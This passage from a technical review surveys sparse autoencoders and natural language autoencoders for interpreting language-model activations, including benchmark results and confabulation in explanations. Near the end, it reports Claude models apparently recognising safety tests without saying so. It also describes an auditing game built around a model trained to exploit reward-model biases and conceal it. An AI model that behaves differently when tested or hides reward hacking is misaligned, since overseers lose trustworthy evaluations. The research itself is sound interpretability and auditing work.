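A linear decoder adds the atoms for "star" and "coffee" in the same way whether the text is about Starbucks or about drinking coffee under the stars. To represent the company, it needs another latent. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder but let the decoder add terms for pairs and triples of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖqᵢⱼₖ

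The vector pᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active, and qᵢⱼₖ does the same for three latents. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. For "star" and "coffee", the product term can add a brand direction that neither atom contains.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE doesn't store a separate vector for each. It first combines the latents into a few dozen shared sums, then squares and cubes those. With two latents, one squared sum is

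(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² = u₁²z₁² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂ + u₂²z₂²

The middle term is the interaction. On GPT-2 small, the extra terms add only about 3% to the number of parameters.

The Starbucks example slightly overstates what PolySAE can do. The decoder still receives only the code, so it can distinguish the company from a coincidence only if their codes differ. If "star" and "coffee" are both active on a token for unrelated reasons, with the same values as for Starbucks, PolySAE adds the brand direction there too.

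Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE mainly with probes, on six classification tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. Each probe could use only one latent, so a high F1 score means a single latent tracks the property well. Across four language models and three sparsity rules (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), the average F1 score was about 8 percentage points higher than for ordinary SAEs. Reconstruction error was similar. On GPT-2 small with TopK, for example, it was 0.55 for PolySAE and 0.52 for the ordinary SAE.

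The advantage is less consistent when the probe can use more latents. This table shows average F1 scores for TopK SAEs. The five-latent scores are the one-latent scores plus the reported gains.

| Model | Ordinary, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Ordinary, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
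| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

On GPT-2 small, most of the gap closes, so the ordinary SAE spread much of the same information over several latents. The ordinary SAE does better on Gemma-2-2B.

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the product terms only record which latents often appear together by comparing the strength of each pair's interaction with how often the pair was active on the same token. The correlation was 0.06, whereas the covariance between an ordinary SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. But covariance is calculated from how latents vary together, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. Interaction strength is calculated from the decoder's weights alone, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The result rules out the explanation that the product terms only record co-occurrence,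 but it doesn't show that they represent compound meanings.

There is some direct evidence that they do. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched the compound concept their two latents suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9. A second experiment steered GPT-2 small by adding PolySAE's atoms for two concepts to its activations. With the atoms for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with Keystone XL, while an ordinary SAE's atoms gave the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better for 21 of 27 compound concepts. However, the steering added only the two atoms, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the product term, so it supports the claim that PolySAE learns better atoms rather than that its interactions work.

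Koromilas and colleagues point out that PolySAE's atoms no longer have a fixed effect. The encoder hasn't changed, so it is as easy as before to find what activates the "coffee" latent. But removing that latent takes away only the coffee direction on one token, and on another also the brand direction and any others it forms with active latents. A full description of a latent would have to include the other latents it interacts with. The shared sums limit how much these effects can vary, but a reader can't work out the effects from a list of atoms.

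### Concepts that form a curve or surface

The assumption that each concept has a single direction fails for concepts that form a circle, such as the days of the week, where Sunday is next to Monday. Mathematicians call smooth shapes like this manifolds.

A linear decoder can rebuild a circle, but sparsity affects which atoms it uses. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, four atoms pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two active latents. Seven atoms, one per day, can rebuild each day with one active latent. Training favours the seven atoms because they give a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty, but you then can't tell from any single latent that the days form a circle.

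*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold. In shattering, different atoms cover different parts of it. In dilution, many atoms overlap and no small group can reconstruct it.

The researchers first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were. Dilution was also the usual result on real activations from Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers tried five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents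 than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, for example, most SAEs used some latents that responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without representing a curved concept in a form anyone could recognise from its latents.

These shapes seem to affect the model's predictions. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the predictions changed smoothly. The shapes may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle among atoms.

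One way to recover a shape is to group latents after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which latents are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by the similarity of the atoms failed, because atoms that cover different parts of a shape needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

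### Bilinear autoencoders

A more radical option is to make the latents themselves curved. In a bilinear autoencoder, described by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the input:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

Summing the outputs of such latents gives other quadratic expressions. For example, if one latent computes x₁ × x₁ and another computes x₂ × x₂, their sum, x₁² + x₂², is constant on any circle centered at the origin. Two latents can therefore describe a circle by an equation instead of dividing it into pieces.

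The decoder rebuilds all the products of pairs of input coordinates, xᵢxⱼ, rather than the input itself. An activation with 1,024 coordinates has about a million such products, but Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the squared error so that training never has to compute them explicitly. An input and its negative get the same code, since (2, 1) and (−2, −1), for example, have the same products. Rebuilding products also means that the reconstruction error isn't directly comparable with an ordinary SAE's.

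Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, adding a step that mixes latents so that related ones form groups. They used only the weights to choose three directions for each group, then plotted activations along them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. They inspected about 50 groups, and roughly half had some curved structure. This evidence is weaker than for the other redesigns because it rests on looking at plots. The researchers leave to future work whether changing these shapes would change the model's behaviour.

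They also report that autoencoders trained from different seeds are more than 99% similar. That figure measures the similarity of the complete mappings from input to reconstruction, so two autoencoders could score 100% with quite different latents, as in the earlier rotation example.

A bilinear latent has a fixed meaning in the sense that its formula and its contribution to the rebuilt products don't depend on which other latents are active. We can also calculate from the weights what a combination of latents represents. But a latent's contribution is a pattern of products, not a direction in the model's activations. This makes it harder to label with a single word than an ordinary atom, and we have to convert it into a direction before we can add it to an activation to steer the model.

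## Do features that reconstruct well match what the network represents?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against them directly. They can make this check on synthetic data, where they choose the features. On real activations, they compare trained SAEs with SAEs deliberately restricted so that they shouldn't be able to learn much.

### Recovering known features

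In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional data from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active in each input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, then looked for atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a true feature.

When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. On a real model, 67% would not have looked like a failure, since Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The true dictionary could have reconstructed everything, so the dictionary that BatchTopK learned was worse even at reconstruction.

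Wrong atoms can do this well because 3,200 directions are crowded in 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to an input typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so that atom alone explains about 0.35², or 12%, of the input's squared length. A second atom can explain part of what remains, and so on, up to twenty atoms.

Some encoders exploit this overlap especially well. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and includes a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its atoms one at a time. This SAE explained the most variance of the five designs tested, but its atoms matched the true features poorly. With the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery of the features got worse.

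Korznikov and colleagues also tried unequal feature frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages make the SAEs look worse than they are, because with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The pattern also fits the theory of atomic features, which guarantees recovery only for sufficiently common ones. Still, someone using an SAE may be looking for a rare feature.

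It isn't clear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents means training can settle on fewer alternatives to the true dictionary. Training problems may also have made the other designs perform worse. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents, so it allows every code that TopK allows. If its encoder can produce those codes, it should be able to reconstruct at least as well. But when the researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench data with an L0 of 20, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance and TopK explained 90%. Matryoshka had the worst recovery in that comparison but the best in the benchmark's own experiments, which scored recovery slightly differently.

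### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a more extreme mismatch. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average, and the SAEs used an L1 penalty. Plascencia varied the penalty, the dictionary size and the share of features that occur only alongside a more general feature, which can lead to absorption.

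In 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. Only 215 of the 51,200 features across the runs (0.42%) met this standard. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed the result. Another 3,300 runs with ordinary small-batch training also failed to recover all the features, although a third of them had too few latents to do so.

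The SAEs reconstructed well because their codes were hardly sparse. An average input activated between about 75 and 123 latents, more than the number of dimensions, and that many atoms can rebuild most inputs without pointing along the true features. The sparsity penalty did little to prevent this, because even at its strongest it would have added only about 0.12 to the loss for the correct code, roughly 1% of the reconstruction loss from an empty code. A TopK SAE limited to eight active latents could not have produced such dense codes.

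Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got a much better result on an easier test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they repeated Conjecture's early experiment and found that an SAE with enough latents and the right L1 penalty recovered the features almost perfectly.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active features | Sparsity rule | Features recovered |
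|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 5 | L1 | Nearly all, at the best penalty |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | L1 | 0–3.6%, depending on the setting |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | BatchTopK | 0.1% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK | 99.9% |

Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK succeeded on the most crowded data. Shi and colleagues point out that results also depend on how success is defined. In Plascencia's best setting, 3.6% of features had a separate atom at the 0.95 similarity threshold, but about 13% had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.90.

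Synthetic data suit SAEs unusually well because every feature is a direction, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This argument for taking the failures seriously holds only if the synthetic data aren't harder in some other way, and some of them probably are. In SynthSAEBench, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which the researchers estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the overlap is greater, at about 0.35.

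### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.
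- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so training can change only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents become active.

Besides reconstruction, the evaluation used three tests. The interpretability score measures the accuracy of machine-written descriptions of the latents, and sparse probing trains a classifier on one latent or a few. The third test, causal editing, replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving other facts unchanged.

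The headline result is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
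|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

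The scores should also be compared with that of an edit that does nothing, which should be about 0.5 because such an edit fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. One baseline trained on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore weak, but the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a success.

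Interpretability and probing tests depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still be trained when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen-encoder baseline is more informative for these tests. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that *SAEBench* reports for probing the model's own coordinates at this layer.

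The probing test is also too noisy to settle small differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on one SAE for the same layer and estimated that two single scores should differ by at least 0.035 before anyone relies on the difference. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs, but the trained SAE's score still varied by about 0.03 between runs.

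### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. At that limit, an atom of length 1 is

d = 0.8w + 0.6v

where w is its random starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to w. Training can choose v freely. If v lies along a true feature, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

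Several atoms can also share the same v. The sum of four such atoms has a component of 2.4 along v, while their unrelated random parts mostly cancel and have a combined length of about 1.6. This gives the sum a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the feature. The encoder can also learn, so the soft-frozen SAE is far from a random baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but their calculation ignores partial alignment.

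They also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 0.95, an atom can still have a similarity of 0.31 with a learned direction. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, and single-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Much of the performance therefore remains when atoms can move only slightly. In an ordinary training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most atoms had barely turned, and ended at 0.86.

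These experiments support Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a high score on the usual tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's features. They don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and the researchers explicitly say they are criticising the evaluation methods rather than SAEs as a whole.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

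In the larger models, machine-written descriptions predicted the latents' activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Explained variance was often similar too. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the descriptions then predicted activity little better than guessing.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network can't compute anything sophisticated, but it preserves the identity of each token. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

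Wx = (WD)z

so the same sparse code still describes the result, with new atoms WD. The SAE can find these atoms and give them accurate labels, although the network has learned nothing.

One latent from an untrained network was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, sports shoes and medical training equipment, so it tracked the word regardless of its meaning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

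According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to how descriptions were written and scored. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe, which inflates the average for random networks. In other settings, however, Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer models, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in untrained ones. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more from trained networks, and argue only that an average interpretability score can't show this.

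### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

As in end-to-end training, researchers can put the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *SAEBench* reports the result as the fraction of loss recovered:

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the original model's loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. Like the KL score in the C²R results, the score runs from 0 (as bad as setting the activation to zero) to 1 (no increase in loss).

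A reconstruction can score highly and still do considerable damage, because the score compares it with deleting a whole layer's activation, which is very destructive. Suppose the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.45. The score is 8.55/9, or 95%. But the 0.45 increase in loss multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by e^(−0.45), or about 0.64. For comparison, the ordinary SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 increased the loss by 0.145, a factor of about 0.87.

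The remaining loss means that the reconstruction leaves out something the later layers use, so an SAE's latents can't fully account for what the model does. A small loss is good evidence that the code as a whole keeps what those layers use. It doesn't show how the code divides that information among latents, because a rotated dictionary that gives the same reconstructions must also give the same predictions. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, soft-frozen SAEs did about as well on this test as fully trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, and sometimes better.

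Good reconstruction doesn't require a sparse combination of concepts. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex replaced each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster and explained 72–87% of the variance, which is comparable to basic SAEs but below the better ones. Each activation uses only one centre, much like an SAE with a single active latent.

### Reconstruction compared with other measures

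SAEBench tests whether SAEs that reconstruct better also do better on other tests. It compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, and the main comparisons mostly use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka came fifth. Yet Matryoshka generally did best on absorption, sparse probing, causal editing and two further tests of whether latents keep concepts apart. ReLU SAEs, the original design with an L1 penalty, recovered the least loss, but those with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores.

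Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability, but it made absorption clearly worse in every design except Matryoshka. Someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction would therefore often choose one whose latents have more arbitrary exceptions.

Some of these other measures are unreliable. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and compared their test scores with their true quality. Sparse probing scores correlated fairly well with how closely the atoms matched the true features. Two other tests did worse. One, which removes a misleading correlation from a classifier, ranked 11 trained SAEs above a perfect SAE built from the true features. The other's scores had almost no correlation with the match at its usual setting. On real activations, both tests' scores fell as training progressed when the largest number of latents was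 removed.

Chanin's results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs but do not affect their advantages in absorption, probing and causal editing. Reconstruction error has the advantage of being much less noisy than any of the other measures, so researchers can use it to detect small changes in an SAE reliably, even though those changes may not improve its latents.

### Are SAEs more useful than simpler methods?

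If SAEs find the directions a model uses, those directions should help people detect concepts and control the model. Several groups tested this in 2025, and Chanin summarises their results. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it or steering with the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with logistic regression on the activations. They expected SAEs to have an advantage in difficult conditions, such as scarce data, wrong labels or a change in the type of text, but logistic regression did better. Google DeepMind reported similar problems on a safety-related classification task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

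These failures are serious for anyone who already has labelled examples of a concept, but they are weaker evidence about whether the concept's direction exists. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a direction, and logistic regression trained on labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.97. The best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features and learned the features imperfectly, even though they were present.

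In later work, SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, on AxBench's steering tests when researchers used a supervised procedure to select and label the latents. This suggests that the SAEs' earlier poor results came partly from choosing the wrong latents or labeling them incorrectly. But the procedure needs labels, so it doesn't help with concepts nobody has thought of.

People use SAEs mainly to find such concepts, and tests with labelled data are a poor measure of how well SAEs do this. SAEBench acknowledges that its labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents and involve only a fraction of each SAE's latents. An SAE could do worse than logistic regression on every concept in a benchmark and still reveal a useful concept outside it. To show that it had, researchers would need to test how the latent for that concept affects the model, as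 Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script.

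## Does reconstruction work when the concepts are written in plain language?

An SAE's latents have no names, so someone has to describe each one and test the description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step because its code is English text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a very similar method.

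The decoder has far more capacity than an SAE's list of atoms. It starts as a copy of the language model under study, so its weights already relate text on a topic, such as Korean history, to the activations that text produces. The description can therefore omit some of the information needed to reconstruct the activations.

### How it works

The encoder, called the verbalizer, is another copy of the same language model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe an activation, and the activation replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a few short passages. The decoder, called the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

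Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, explained variance is typically 0.3–0.4.

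The two models then train together to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is its reconstruction. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because it has to choose particular words and the error can't flow back through those choices, so it learns by reinforcement learning. On the open models, each training step works like this:

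1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. A description's reward is minus the squared error.
3. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reconstructor also gets a small update towards the correct activation.

If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, training favours the first and discourages the third.

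This reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as explained variance rose. So the researchers add a KL penalty for moving the verbalizer's word probabilities away from their values after the warm start. With both the warm start and the penalty, explained variance reached 0.6–0.8 and the text remained legible English, although its quality declined steadily.

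### What the explanations revealed

To test whether explanations also became more informative, the researchers used five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose with explained variance, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

In one case study, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

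In another experiment, the prompt told the model that even numbers would be rewarded, although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steering in the same way made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

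The explanations also helped the researchers find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model used it, so the researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not. They later found such data.

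Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of cases on a destructive coding test and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These rates depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a transcript if the explanation of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens refers to a test. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

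The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits without access to the model's training data. The agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

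That is an improvement, but most audits still failed. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases without mentioning reward models. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, searching worked well, and using the NLA as well did not improve the results.

### Informative explanations with mostly false claims

The explanations also contain many confabulations, or claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. For example, the explanation of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy was 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and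 24% for details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for reconstruction, even though removing a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, using another language model as the judge. First, the judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. It was right 79–86% of the time. Then it compared the explanation with the source, claim by claim. It found 76–93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. (It skipped predictions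 about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, neither of which it could check.)

One of their examples shows how both results can be true. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three different real names, all wrong. A reader would still learn from it that the passage was about a person's real name, and the reconstructor can use that information too.

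Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models. As explained variance rose, so did an index that combines false claims and writing defects, with correlations of 0.78–0.96. Higher explained variance is therefore no assurance of more accurate claims, although the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since both quantities change during training. The contrast with the flat rate in the Claude models may come from the models or from how each group judged the claims.

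### Information that earns no reward

Part of the problem may lie in asking for a single reconstruction. A description usually fits many activations. Let H be an activation drawn from those that fit it, μ their average, and u the reconstructor's answer. H and u both have length 1, so

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

and the average loss is 2 − 2 μ·u. This is lowest when u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

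best possible loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The reward therefore depends on the average of the activations that fit a description, however they are spread around it.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Without a description, their average is (0, 0) and the best loss is 2. The description "horizontal" leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which also average to (0, 0), so the loss is still 2. The description "right or up" leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average has a length of 0.71, so the loss falls to 0.59. Only the second description lowers the loss, although both are true and equally informative.

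Exact cancellation is probably rare in real activations. But a true detail that barely moves the average will hardly improve the reconstruction, while a false detail that moves the average in the right direction will improve it more.

### A decoder that removes noise

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The copy is

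aH + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise, and the verbalizer earns more when its description makes this easier.

Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5), with noise 0.6 times as strong as the signal. Without a description, "right" and "up" look almost equally likely, so the best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best guess moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008, whereas the same description did not reduce the error before.

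The reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels. An almost clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the description, and a copy that is pure noise brings back the original problem, so most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between. In the four-direction example, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 higher than the reward for an uninformative description. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

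The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs retrained in the original way. False claims are those the judge found unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | False claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
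| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of false claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with little change in classification accuracy. It mostly prevented the usual increase in confabulation during training, so most claims were still false at the end.

The new reward may not have caused all of this improvement. Flow-NLA also scores descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the current one, which could make training steadier. The theory explains why more kinds of information earn a reward, but not why the claims should be truer. Lek and colleagues accept that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording.

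### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more general objection to any reward based on reconstruction, that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to find the right vector, the second could be replaced by a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

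The experiment with "rewarded" and "penalized" seems to count against this, since changing one word about the activation's role altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that such a word improves the reconstruction score only through where it moves the vector, so a false word that moved it to the same place would score just as well. They also point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

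Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the objection into a proof. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, so that the reconstruction of h is R(V(h)). Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "French" and "German" wherever they occur. Now apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads the text:

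R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

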